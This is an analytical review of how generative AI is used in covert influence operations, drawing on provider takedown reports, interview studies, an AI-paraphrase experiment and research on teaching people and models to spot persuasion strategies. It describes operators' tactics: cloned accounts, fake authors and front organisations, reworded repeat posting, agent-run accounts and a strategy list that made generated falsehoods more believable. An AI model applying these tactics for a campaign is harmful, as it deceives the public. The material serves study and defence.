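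A network that Anthropic linked to the Iranian opposition group MEK cloned a real activist's Telegram account. It gave Claude about 8,400 of the activist's posts to imitate, then used it to hold political conversations with the activist's contacts. The network also had a formal review process in which correctors reported to managers and a committee approved content. The Penn State categories describe what one entrant did alone, so they cannot record who in an organisation made each change.

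### From a false quotation to a false institution

Authority referencing in the Penn State study meant adding an invented source to a story. In several of the exposed operations, the person or organisation supposedly behind the story was fake or had no real connection with it.

| What is false | Example | What a checker can test |
|---|---|---|
| A source quoted in the story | Dr Ada Puddle on the Little Marrow ducks | Whether she exists and said it |
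| The author | An invented scholar, "Dr Manuel Godsin" | Whether the university or employer has any record of the author |
| The credit on a genuine text | A migration study under a food scientist's name | Where the text first appeared, and under whose name |
| An expert's affiliation | Scholars listed by the Burke Institute | Whether the expert confirms it |
| The organisation's independence | The Social Research Center | Who controls and pays for it |

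OpenAI found 53 articles from the Russian-linked operation in Africa credited to "Godsin", who was said to have a doctorate from the University of Bergen. Neither the university's library nor Norway's national research archive had any record of such a person. The photograph used for Godsin also appeared on the profile of a law student in St Petersburg.

An operation can also copy a real organisation's identity. Anthropic describes a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood and links it to officials in the United Arab Emirates. The operator copied the identity of a Swiss organisation to create a front group, which published human-rights reports. The operator also copied the identity of a Sudanese human-rights organisation and had Claude help write testimony for two named people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council. Neither person's testimony was to mention the Emirates. Anthropic couldn't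 confirm that either person delivered it.

A fake institution can pass the checks that expose an invented quotation. If the Institute of Pond Behaviour had a website, a list of professors and a published report on duck queues, a quotation from the report would pass those checks. The checker would also have to find out whether the institute was independent of the people spreading the story. Asking the listed professors would often answer that quickly, as it did with the Council on Foreign Relations' experts.

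The Social Research Center would be harder to expose this way because its researchers were real people who apparently did the work they described. A detector that checks only the text of each article might correctly find nothing false. Evidence of the deception would have to come from other sources, such as payment or account records or the operators' own reports.

A coder should therefore record false authors and organisations separately from authority referencing. A false byline added to a finished draft belongs in both categories. A fake institute set up a year before the story isn't a change to any draft, but recording only what the text contains would miss the main reason readers might trust the story.

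### What a provider can and cannot see

A provider sees only what people do with its own model. OpenAI investigated the Burke Institute through its promotional posts. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Meta used information from OpenAI and found that the operators had also tried to place fabricated research papers by fictitious authors on academic hosting sites. The user behind the "Godsin" articles asked ChatGPT for prompts to use with Google's Gemini. The Russian operation in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) made videos with other companies' tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described such use of several models as increasingly common.

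When a model refuses a request, its provider may not see what the user does next. OpenAI reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The campaign seems to have gone ahead without ChatGPT's help, but OpenAI learned this only because the user later asked ChatGPT to edit status reports. Those reports also mentioned models that the operators ran themselves, which no outside provider could monitor.

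This limited view may exaggerate how much operators use models for office work. Someone who wrote articles with a privately run model and reports with ChatGPT would appear in OpenAI's records only as a writer of reports. A report to a superior also identifies an account as part of an operation far more clearly than a request for an article about Ukraine, so investigators are more likely to find the people who write such reports. Linvill thinks the Russians' use of AI to save work helped get them caught. The provider reports are good evidence that operators use models to write reports, translate and edit, but not of how common each use is.

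Providers also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic states that its published cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical misuse. Counts of strategies across such reports would therefore mostly reflect what the companies found interesting.

OpenAI had a direct interest in its June report, because it depends on data centres and "Tech and Tariffs" was linked to accounts that attacked the company. Those accounts falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had been compromised, though OpenAI's models didn't write their posts. Opposing data centres is an ordinary political position, and the report is no reason to suspect that opponents are foreign agents. OpenAI calls the debate legitimate and found no sign that the campaign had shifted public opinion.

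Deciding who was responsible requires more inference than describing what the accounts did. OpenAI can often show that its model produced text that a particular account later posted. To link the operators to a country or an organisation, it relies on clues such as the language of their requests, their vocabulary and the documents they upload. One "Tech and Tariffs" user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters, and others asked about police matters. OpenAI concluded that the accounts probably served the Chinese Communist Party's interests but couldn't identify the operators' institution.

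Anthropic linked the campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood to the United Arab Emirates with high confidence. Its evidence included a file naming senior officials as the intended recipients of the work. The file is a useful clue, but a contractor hoping to win a client could also write such a file, so the conclusion depends on evidence that Anthropic hasn't published in full.

Outsiders can check some of these findings, for example by comparing a copied article with the original or asking a listed expert about the institute, but they usually can't check the chat logs. Wack and colleagues put their DCWeekly data in a public archive, so other researchers can repeat the analysis, but the leaks would be their only evidence of what the operators asked for.

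### How far the operations reached

OpenAI and Anthropic use the six-category Breakout Scale to rate how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Category One covers activity on a single platform that doesn't spread, and Category Four covers operations that reach mainstream media.

| Operation | Rating | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" | One | Little or no engagement with most posts |
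| Kenyan political posts | One | No sign of reaching real people beyond the network of fake accounts and local influencers |
| MEK-linked network | Two | Spread through its own media and accounts; genuine engagement unconfirmed |
| Burke Institute | Low Three | Few views for typical posts; Telegram channels with about 10,000 to 20,000 followers each |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Three | Activity on several platforms; no confirmed effect on policy |
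| Argentinian "cult leader" campaign | Low Four | Single-digit engagement with typical Facebook posts; some articles on regional news sites |
| "Godsin" articles | Low Four | About 3,000 followers for one Facebook page; articles on African news sites |
| Russian operation in Latin America | Five | Fact-checks, official denials and a politician's response |

The scale measures how far content travelled, so an operation can rate highly even if few people read or believed its content. A few articles on small news sites can put an operation in Category Four, while one with thousands of followers on its Telegram channels can remain in Category Three.

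Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the Latin American operation was the first Category Five operation OpenAI had disrupted. The rating reflects a hoax in Peru. In reports to their superiors, the operators claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority by email and persuaded schools to hold events about Ukraine. The events featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one event took place, and a Polish news report about it led a far-right member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

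ChatGPT's documented role in the hoax was to help write the report about it. The operation with the highest rating is therefore poor evidence that AI-written text reaches more people. The operators had a reason to exaggerate in these reports, and NPR says they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. The news coverage makes the Peruvian event more credible than claims that appear only in the operators' reports.

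The account that posts a message can affect how many people see it more than who or what wrote it. A Russian network called Rybar generated short comments in batches and posted them through different accounts. Some comments received tens of thousands of views, while others from the same batch received almost none. OpenAI attributes the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts. According to KQED, OpenAI investigator Ben Nimmo said in 2024 that AI helped operators write and translate more but didn't solve their main problem, which was distribution.

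OpenAI found that campaigns that placed articles in established outlets appeared to reach more people than those that used fake social media accounts. The Iranian operation tried both. Its comments attracted few views or replies, while one outlet that published its articles had nearly two million Facebook followers. The follower count doesn't show how many of them saw the articles, however.

Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles by four of the false journalists. Another false journalist posted on Daily Kos, an American site, but in a community section that anyone can join and where staff don't review posts before publication. Counting Daily Kos as a placement alongside Middle East Monitor somewhat overstates the operation's success with editors.

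## Uses that the strategy categories leave out

The strategy categories describe how someone makes one false story more believable. According to a working paper by Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), people who make political content for a living often have other goals. The paper is called *Generative Propaganda*, as is the DCWeekly study, which was written by different researchers. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues apply the term to any use of generative AI to shape public opinion, whether or not the content is false.

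### What creators and defenders described

Daepp and colleagues spoke to 72 people in 55 interviews around the time of the 2024 national elections in Taiwan and India. The 35 people in Taiwan were "defenders", such as fact-checkers, journalists and officials. The 37 in India also included creators, such as influencers, political consultants and advertisers.

Defenders in both places had expected people to use AI mainly for deceptive depictions of candidates and events. They saw some of these, but fewer than they had feared, and they also saw many other uses. The researchers sorted the depictions of politicians by whether the AI use was obvious or hidden and whether the portrayal was promotional or derogatory.

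| | Obvious use of AI | Hidden use of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Promotional | "Soft fakes", such as a cloned voice of a candidate singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate authorised, such as a speech dubbed into other languages |
| Derogatory | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces on actors bemoaning their failures in a Bollywood scene | "Deepfakes", such as a speech altered to include controversial statements |

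Of these, only deepfakes clearly resemble fake news. A dubbed speech may mislead voters about which languages a candidate speaks, even if the candidate approved every word. The obvious kinds aren't meant to fool anyone, but a clip may still do so if it loses its label as people share it.

The same distinctions apply to text. A comic poem in which the mayor of Little Marrow leads the ducks into battle would be classed as obvious and promotional. A coder could label it "direct prompting", but the label would wrongly suggest that the poem was a false story.

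### Why Indian creators made AI use obvious

The Indian creators said they mainly wanted to change how people saw a candidate, which doesn't require anyone to believe an invented scene is real. The political consultant Ritwick Shrivastav said his team had deliberately made an image of a candidate look like a cartoon. In his view, people who understood the message didn't care whether the image was real.

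Showing that an image was made with AI also reduced the creators' legal risk, since a false depiction could lead to defamation charges. After a deepfake of a Bollywood actress made national news, the prime minister called for a ban on deepfakes. Divyendra Singh Jadoun, who ran a synthetic-media company, stopped making them for a time. He later joined other technologists in publicly pledging to be transparent and decided to put a visible watermark on his work.

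Creators also had reputations to protect. Balram Vishwakarma, who had built a marketing business from a popular Instagram page, said he would lose work if people in his small industry caught him doing anything shady.

These risks matter most to people who can be identified. Indian fact-checkers saw less use of the voice-cloning software ElevenLabs after it introduced a fee of $1 a month. Daepp and colleagues think this was because paying linked users to their real identities. Even a small fee may also have put some people off. People who run anonymous accounts or foreign operations have much less to fear from Indian courts or clients.

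Daepp and colleagues conclude that deception was neither the main motive for using AI nor the main way AI had an effect. The evidence about motive is mostly what Indian creators said about themselves. They had good reasons to deny deceiving people, and those willing to talk to researchers were probably more cautious than average. The team interviewed no creators in Taiwan. The conclusion about effects is much weaker than the one about motive, because interviews can't measure how much any kind of content influenced voters.

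The interviews are still good evidence that professionals use AI to persuade people without relying on a false story, though they can't show how common this is.

### What Taiwan's defenders feared

In Taiwan, people defending against disinformation were more worried about distortion, which means making some narratives seem more common than they are and distracting people from others. Audrey Tang, then the digital minister, compared it to a denial-of-service attack, in which someone sends a website so many requests that real visitors can't use it. The disinformation researcher Tim Niven said only some of the material he saw could be judged true or false.

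A large number of AI-varied posts can influence a discussion without adding a false claim. Shortly before the election, for example, a mistranslated government alert described a satellite flying over Taiwan as a missile. A flurry of AI-varied posts followed, which the researchers describe as an effort to shape how people saw the event.

Indian creators described a similar practice. One influencer said ChatGPT gave him more varied captions for a hashtag campaign than a hired writer would. Campaigns still paid people to post the captions because labour was cheap.

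### An experiment with reworded copies

"CopyPasta" is an old tactic in which many accounts post the same message word for word. In "AIPasta", a language model rewords each copy. In *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale*, Dash, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the rewording makes a difference.

In one study, GPT-3.5 reworded copied posts from two American campaigns of 2020. #StopTheSteal falsely claimed that the presidential election had been stolen, and #Plandemic falsely claimed that elites were using COVID-19 to gain money and power. The reworded posts had a 44% more varied vocabulary and nearly the same meaning.

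In mid-2024, 1,200 US adults took part in the experiment. Of these, 401 saw reworded copies, 405 saw identical copies, and the rest saw control posts. In the first two groups, seven of every ten posts repeated the message. Each person viewed posts about both campaigns and answered questions after each set.

The table shows the differences between groups, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Participants rated belief on a six-point scale. The consensus figures are presumably in percentage points.

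| Outcome | Reworded copies vs control | Identical copies vs control | Reworded vs identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in the exact claim | +0.13 (−0.02 to 0.29) | +0.01 (−0.15 to 0.16) | +0.11 (−0.02 to 0.24) |
| Belief in the broad narrative | +0.02 (−0.11 to 0.15) | +0.08 (−0.05 to 0.21) | −0.06 (−0.19 to 0.07) |
| Belief in a related claim | +0.05 (−0.08 to 0.18) | +0.13 (0.00 to 0.26) | −0.08 (−0.21 to 0.05) |
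| Perceived consensus | +1.73 (0.25 to 3.21) | +1.20 (−0.28 to 2.68) | +0.53 (−0.96 to 2.02) |
| Willingness to share | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.06) | −0.19 (−0.30 to −0.08) | +0.08 (−0.01 to 0.18) |

Neither kind of repetition significantly increased belief. Compared with the control group, people who saw reworded copies thought that slightly more people accepted the false narrative. Identical copies had no significant effect on this measure, but the difference between the two kinds of copy was far from significant. The experiment doesn't show that rewording caused the increase, since repetition alone may have done so.

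The increase could also be due to chance. Dash and colleagues compared each of the two kinds of copy with the control group on six outcomes, including how well people recalled the message. If repetition had no effect and these twelve comparisons were independent, at least one would produce a result this strong about 23% of the time. But the researchers had predicted an increase in perceived consensus before running the experiment, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

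Identical copies made people less willing to share the posts. Reworded copies had no significant effect, but the two kinds of copy again didn't differ significantly from each other. Rewording also didn't disguise the posts' purpose. When asked how much the posts' authors seemed to be trying to persuade people, both groups gave average ratings above 5 out of 6.

In an unplanned analysis, reworded copies increased belief in the exact claim more among Republicans than among Democrats. The difference was 0.30 points, but its interval only just excludes zero, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new study.

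The effects could be larger outside the experiment, because most participants already disbelieved these well-known claims and saw the posts only once. A new claim repeated over several weeks might have more influence. The effects could also be smaller, because few people's feeds are likely to repeat one message in seven posts out of ten, a level that Dash and colleagues call exaggerated.

They also tested five machine-text classifiers on the #StopTheSteal posts. The classifiers averaged between 51% and 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Several were years old, and a short post contains little text to analyse, so this result doesn't show how well current classifiers would do.

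### Why no single post has to be convincing

A simple calculation shows how weak messages can add up. Suppose that a newcomer to Little Marrow thinks there is a 20% chance that most villagers believe the ducks queue for bread. Each post from an apparently independent villager is slight evidence that most do, and multiplies the odds by 1.2. After k such posts, the odds are

O(k) = O(0) × 1.2ᵏ

The starting odds O(0) are 0.25, or one to four. One post raises the probability from 20% to 23%, while ten raise it to about 61%. If the newcomer recognises all ten as copies of one message, they should count as one post, and the probability should be about 23%.

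None of the ten posts has to convince the newcomer, who can think that every villager is wrong about the ducks and still overestimate how many of them believe the story. That overestimate could later affect what the newcomer believes or is willing to say in public, although Dash and colleagues found no overall increase in belief. Their participants also changed their estimates of consensus much less than this calculation would suggest.

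Crowding out other posts requires even less of each post, because one that readers ignore still takes up space that another could have filled. Someone who wants to fill a discussion therefore has little reason to polish each post.

### What coding single articles misses

**Repetition and translation** are visible only when a coder compares several texts. Anthropic found a commercial network that used Claude to produce at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages for roughly 70 invented news sites. The network sometimes rewrote one source story in opposite political directions for different audiences. A coder reading one version might record fact distortion or ordinary slant, but would miss that the same operator had published the opposite version elsewhere. *IO Factory* (2026), a simulation study, warns of coordinated campaigns that look scattered when accounts are examined individually.

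Translation can also remove clues to who is responsible. Taiwan's defenders used to recognise some foreign operations by their mistakes in converting simplified Chinese characters to traditional ones, but AI now helps operators avoid those mistakes. Faster translation can create a different clue, though. Ethan Tu, the founder of Taiwan AI Labs, became suspicious of accounts that were arguing on a Taiwanese forum and in English in the United States at the same time.

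**False personas** can make an accurate article deceptive. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes invented people with matching AI-generated photographs and videos, backed by biographies and research articles.

**Distribution** affects how many people see a text, but the three layers don't record it. Meta found an Israeli influence-for-hire network that increased the reach of its own posts by commenting on them from automated accounts. Such comments may be relevant and contain no false claims. Anthropic found that operations reached the largest genuine audiences when state media carried their content, including by radio and satellite. A script would get the same labels whether a national broadcaster used it or it went unread on a website.

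MANYFAKE does not include **images or video**, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Indian consultants told Daepp and colleagues that they could now make videos of messages they would once have sent as text or still images. Videos are harder to trace because most video platforms don't let fact-checkers search for an earlier copy of a clip.

Meta says that every covert network described in its report used some generative AI. That covers both a network that used AI only for a profile photo and one that automated its production of text, images and video, so the finding shows how widespread the technology is but not how much each network depended on it.

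**Campaigns that are one-sided but true** give fact-checkers nothing to correct. According to Meta, a Russian network paid to promote genuine Reuters and Politico articles about the Kremlin envoy Kirill Dmitriev to American readers. The readers didn't know who was paying to show them the articles. The network also planted favourable coverage on news sites that publish for money, and surveyed Americans to find out whether they viewed him positively.

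The same network asked people leading questions and advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. People may really have given those answers, so a checker would need to read the questions to find the problem, not just compare the percentages with the survey data.

The four credibility changes made to single articles also don't properly cover removing information. Anthropic describes a site that republished articles from Russian and Chinese state-aligned outlets without naming the source. In another case, a user told Claude to remove its warnings that claims were unverified. "Style adjustment" is the nearest label, but deleting a warning changes what readers learn about the evidence. A project could add "removal" as a fifth credibility change, for cases where a log or an earlier version shows what is missing.

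To cover most of the other omitted uses, coders would need a separate record of the campaign. It could link texts that carry the same message, list the languages and accounts involved, and note who paid for distribution, if known. Coders could then keep the existing labels for articles and use the record to describe the whole operation.

### Whether the categories carry over to political actors

Wang and colleagues expect political actors to use much the same strategies as the competition entrants and to differ mainly in their target or topic. The exposed operations partly support this. Their operators rewrote existing articles, asked for a particular tone and sent drafts back with feedback. The categories can describe all of these practices.

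Political actors also differ in their aims. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the most influential campaigns have mainly tried to weaken trust in information generally, and that the resulting confusion can matter as much as any one story. The competition rewarded believable stories, but someone trying to weaken trust doesn't need each story to be believed and may even benefit from stories that contradict each other.

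The categories can therefore still describe how someone wrote a false article. But more than the target and topic will change, contrary to the expectation, because the effort spent on each text and its purpose also vary. MANYFAKE's detection rates are so only weak evidence of how detectable a campaign of short comments, cartoons and genuine articles would be.

Chatbot companies could use their own records to test the claim that the strategy categories leave out much of what political operators do with their models. Two coders could use the logs to label a random sample of political texts from accounts the companies had banned. The companies could then publish the share of texts that fit no category without revealing anything about the prompts.

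### When software agents do the revising

"Collaboration" means something different when people only set goals and leave the drafting and revising to agents, programs that carry out tasks without step-by-step instructions. Anthropic found that operators increasingly relied on standing files of instructions instead of individual prompts, and reused some files almost word for word across hundreds of sessions. If such a file requires an expert quotation in every article, a person has chosen authority referencing once for what may be thousands of texts. A coder should label that choice in the file and separately record any changes the agent made on its own. Evidence of full automation is more limited. US officials told The New York Times that agents had handled every stage of some campaigns, from opening accounts to coordinating messages, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed,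 private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026). IntelEye, one of the firms involved, said that about 1,000 of its agent-run accounts had worked, but that they were part of defensive research and hadn't been very successful. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), simulated agents coordinated without human guidance in much the same way as real influence operations, but a simulation can't show what operators use. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that fully autonomous campaigns are still mainly experimental, and that the more immediate risk is mixed operations in which people supply judgement, local knowledge and access to accounts. People in these operations may edit fewer texts but still decide what the campaign is for and which accounts it uses.

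## Teaching the strategies to readers and to detection models

Most readers see only a finished claim, often before any fact-checker has examined it. Some researchers therefore teach people to recognise techniques that many false claims share. These techniques also appear in true claims, so learning to spot them can make people doubt accurate news, as the warning in the Penn State competition may have done.

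### Games and videos about manipulation

Psychological inoculation is named after vaccination. People see a weak, harmless example of a manipulation technique and learn why it misleads, in the hope that they will resist stronger examples later. Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2019), in *Fake news game confers psychological resistance against online misinformation*, applied the idea in Bad News, an online game in which players act as fake news producers and learn six techniques, including polarisation, appeals to emotion and conspiracy theories.

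In an early test, people believed false posts less after playing Bad News. But the test used 18 false posts and only three true ones, so it could hardly show whether players had become more discerning or just more doubtful. For *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four student teams in Canada repeated the test with 24 false posts and eight true ones. They had 353 students rate the posts before and after playing either Bad News or Tetris. Among the Bad News players, belief fell by 0.58 standard deviations for false posts and 0.51 for true ones.

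A measure called AUC separates discernment from general doubt. It is the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen true item, T, as more believable than a randomly chosen false one, F, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(T > F) + ½P(T = F)

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Someone who lowers every rating by one point keeps the same AUC, because the order of the items hasn't changed. Graham and colleagues found that playing Bad News had no effect on AUC. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies of Bad News and a similar game, Go Viral!, and reached the same conclusion.

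Two larger reviews disagree about whether inoculation improves discernment. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discernment without making people more sceptical overall. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, which covers 30 experiments and 30,530 people, reports that inoculation only made people more likely to call things false, while financial incentives improved discernment. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, points out that the 33 experiments came from inoculation's proponents. That is a good reason to want independent replications, but it doesn't explain why the reviews disagree.

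Part of the explanation may be that many experiments test whether people can recognise manipulation, which differs from recognising falsehood because true posts can be manipulative and false ones can be written calmly. For example, *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* reports that 50-second videos helped people tell manipulative posts from other posts, while 20-second versions mostly didn't.

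Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, ran five studies with 7,286 people, using true and false headlines and varying whether each one contained emotional manipulation. A video about emotional manipulation helped people notice it but didn't help them tell true headlines from false ones. People got better at telling them apart only when the researchers paired the video with a prompt to think about accuracy, and they did so by believing true headlines more.

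### A list drawn from finished claims

Guo, Ye, Xie and Mei derived a list of techniques to teach from claims that fact-checkers had examined, whereas researchers usually choose the techniques themselves. For *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, published in October 2026, they collected 214,646 claims in 51 languages, which 236 organisations had checked between January 2019 and April 2024. They used GPT-4o to describe up to five persuasive tactics in each claim. This produced about 28,000 different descriptions, which two researchers merged into 48 strategies. They placed 37 of these in 13 groups, such as authority, social proof and appeal to fear, and left the other 11 ungrouped.

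Authority and emotional appeal were the most common groups, each appearing in about 65% of claims. Appeal to fear appeared in 30%. Guo and colleagues don't report how often human coders would agree with GPT-4o's labels.

Their list answers a different question from the one that Wang and colleagues drew from the Penn State entrants' accounts.

| | List from creators' accounts | List from finished claims |
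|---|---|---|
| What a label records | Something a person did | Something GPT-4o recognised in the text |
| Use of authority | 20% of stories (authority referencing) | 65% of claims (authority) |
| Specific detail | 8% (contextual enhancement) | 4% (specificity) |
| True material among the false | 2% (fact injection) | 0.4% (partial truth) |
| Revision practices | Recorded if the creator mentioned them | Not recorded |

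The percentages aren't comparable, even where the categories sound alike. The closest match for authority referencing is "false attribution", which GPT-4o found in 24% of claims. But the new strategies, like the labels for propaganda techniques, apply whether or not a text is true, so an accurate quotation from a real expert counts as authority referencing.

The list defines "fabrication" as creating false information with the intention to deceive, and GPT-4o applied that label to 1.2% of claims. The wider group, which also includes unverified claims, covers 12%, and manipulated information covers 34%. Guo and colleagues see this as consistent with misinformation distorting information more often than inventing it. But a model that reads only the claim often can't tell an invention from a distortion. In the competition, where the creators described what they did, false statement expansion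 was four times as common as fact distortion.

For anyone trying to detect falsehoods, the larger problem is that the list comes almost entirely from doubtful claims. Fact-checkers had rated 76% of them false or misleading, 19% unclear and only 4% true. A technique is evidence of falsehood only if it is more common in false claims than in true ones:

odds of falsehood after seeing the technique = odds before × P(technique | false) / P(technique | true)

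If 65% of false claims and 65% of true claims appeal to authority, finding such an appeal doesn't help a reader judge whether a claim is true. The new list gives a rough estimate of how often false claims use each strategy, but not how often true claims do. The researchers could have compared the two groups, because the collection also contains about 9,200 claims rated true. However, fact-checkers tend to pick claims that look suspicious, so these true claims wouldn't represent ordinary true news.

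### The briefing and its reminder

Guo and colleagues turned the list into a briefing for models and people. It defines the 13 groups, reports how common each one is, and describes which pairs appear together unusually often or seldom. They measured each pair with

log₂(observed claims with both / expected claims with both)

A score of 1 means that the pair appears together twice as often as expected, and −1 means half as often. The briefing includes 33 pairs with scores of at least 0.5 in either direction, and 31 of them appear together less often than expected. This is partly because GPT-4o could give each claim only five labels, so every label it used left less room for others. When the researchers allowed for this limit, all 33 pairs kept their direction, but 11 became noticeably weaker.

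The full briefing ends with a reminder that a persuasion strategy describes "how a claim is communicated, not whether it is true". The version for models adds that real experts and real events also appear in persuasive claims, and tells the model to be sceptical only of claims that both use the strategies and seem implausible.

The researchers tested the briefing on 280 claims about events that took place after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended in October 2023. For each event, the set included both true claims, 40 in all, and false ones that GPT-4o had written, 240 in all. GPT-4o-mini rated how believable each claim was, from 1 to 7, while role-playing as 50 US adults whose profiles came from their answers to more than 500 survey questions. The researchers measured discernment as the gap between its average ratings of true and false claims. They repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Flash and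 later gave people human versions of the briefings.

| Briefing | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 0.88 | 2.05 |
| Prompt to think about accuracy | 0.77 | 1.16 | 2.17 |
| Reminder alone | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.96 |
| Strategies without the reminder | 1.61 | 0.44 | 2.15 |
| Strategies with the reminder | 2.06 | 1.96 | 2.28 |

The Gemini figures cover only the false claims that the model classified as ones it had no factual basis to judge, so comparisons are fairest within each column.

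With the full briefing, GPT-4o-mini's average rating of true claims rose from 4.03 to 4.69 and its average rating of false claims fell from 3.25 to 2.63, widening the gap from 0.77 to 2.06 points. Adding the reminder to the strategies widened the gap by 0.45 points but didn't help the model rank the claims more accurately (AUC was about 0.82 without the reminder and 0.81 with it).

Gemini depended much more on the reminder. When it received the strategies alone, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims halved from 0.88 to 0.44 points, because its rating of true claims fell from 5.26 to 4.82 while its rating of false ones stayed at 4.38. With the reminder, its rating of true claims rose to 5.40 and its rating of false ones fell to 3.44, a gap of 1.96 points.

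Two features of the experiment may have inflated the gains. The models had to name the strategies in each claim before rating it, but only when the briefing included strategies, so some of the improvement could come from the extra analysis. The strategies were also unusually well suited to telling these true and false claims apart. The generator had received information about the strategies when writing 192 of the 240 false claims, while the true claims were mostly dry statements, such as the theme of a conference. True news about a war or an epidemic can be frightening and cite many official sources, so a model might find it much harder to tell apart from false claims.

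Tests on published articles and posts give some independent support. *PCoT* (Modzelewski, Sosnowski and colleagues, 2025) had models look for six kinds of persuasion in a text, explain what they found, and only then decide whether it was disinformation. Across five models and five collections of news and social media posts, this improved detection by an average of 15% over competing methods. Two of the collections contained only articles published after the models' training data ended. Because the improvement was measured by F1 score, it doesn't show whether the models became more suspicious of credible articles. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available.

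### What the briefing did for people

Without a briefing, people did much better than the simulated judges. In July 2026, Guo and colleagues randomly assigned 749 US adults to the five briefings and had each person rate seven true and 13 false claims from the same set. Those given no briefing had a gap of 2.05 points, almost the same as GPT-4o-mini's after the full briefing.

The full briefing increased people's gap by 0.23 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.12 to 0.58, so the gain wasn't statistically significant. The experiment was too small to detect an effect of this size reliably. The number of people needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it is about

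n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the gain in standard deviations, which was 0.15. Detecting a gain of that size takes about 700 people per group, but the experiment had between 140 and 155.

The gain was larger on claims whose topics people didn't know well (0.42 points, 0.03 to 0.80) than on familiar ones (0.04, −0.43 to 0.50). This makes sense, because someone who knows the facts has less reason to rely on how a claim is worded. In a planned test, the effects of the briefings depended on familiarity (p = 0.0004), but the test covered all five groups together, so it is weaker evidence about the full briefing in particular. People rated their familiarity after the briefing, which could have influenced their ratings, although the average rating was similar in every group.

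Belief in true claims did not fall. It averaged between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, and the data rule out with reasonable confidence a drop of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation. The estimated gain came from false claims, whose average rating fell from 3.03 to 2.80. In the study by Pennycook and colleagues, by contrast, people improved by believing true headlines more.

People who learned the strategies without the reminder believed true claims as much as everyone else, so the experiment doesn't show that human readers need the reminder. It is still worth including because it takes a few seconds to read and Gemini did badly without it.

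Other parts of the lesson may have helped too. Participants practised identifying strategies in three claims and received feedback, and Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, in *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, found that such exercises improve inoculation games. The full briefing also took longer, with a median completion time of 33 minutes, compared with 26 for people without a briefing. Among those assigned to learn the strategies, 15% dropped out, compared with 8% of the others, so the people who remained may have been more patient or motivated. An equally long lesson on another subject would help separate the effect of the strategies from that of time and effort.

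Few participants explicitly used what they had learned. They named a taught strategy in 4.1% of their explanations for rating false claims after the full briefing, compared with 1.3% without a briefing. Some may have noticed a strategy without mentioning it.

### The same list in a deceiver's hands

A list of strategies could also help someone write more convincing falsehoods. To measure this, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o generate 2,000 false claims about 20 events, giving it different amounts of information about the strategies. They then used GPT-4o-mini to simulate a panel of 100 people rating the claims.

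Claims that GPT-4o generated without the list had an average believability of 2.68 out of 7, compared with 2.94 for those it generated with the most effective version of the list. Fact-checked claims that had circulated online about the same events were still more believable, averaging 3.13.

Giving the judges the full briefing lowered the score of the most believable generated claims to about 2.36, below that of claims generated without the list. But the judges rated only false claims in this comparison, so general suspicion could explain the drop, as it could with MANYFAKE. The generator also had no chance to adapt to the briefing, as a persistent deceiver might.

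These results are weak evidence about human readers. No person rated the 2,000 claims, because the researchers considered it inappropriate to show people so much deliberately persuasive false material. The panel was one model answering under 100 different profiles, which isn't equivalent to 100 independent people. Its narrow error margins measure how much the ratings varied between profiles, not how well they match human reactions.

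There is direct evidence that such profiles are poor substitutes for people. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built simulated people from the same survey data and asked them and their human counterparts the same questions in 19 new studies. Across 164 outcomes, including willingness to share misinformation, the average correlation between a person's answers and their simulation's was only 0.20. The simulations varied less than people on 154 outcomes and tended to be better informed and more rational. Their full profiles predicted individual answers no more accurately than 14 demographic facts did. Most of these tests used GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o-mini, but several other models did no better.

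Simulated and real people also responded differently in the briefing experiments. The full briefing widened the gap by 1.29 points for simulated people and 0.23 points for real people. The 0.26-point advantage that the list gave the generator could therefore be larger, smaller or absent with human readers. That result is more relevant to platforms that use models to screen posts.

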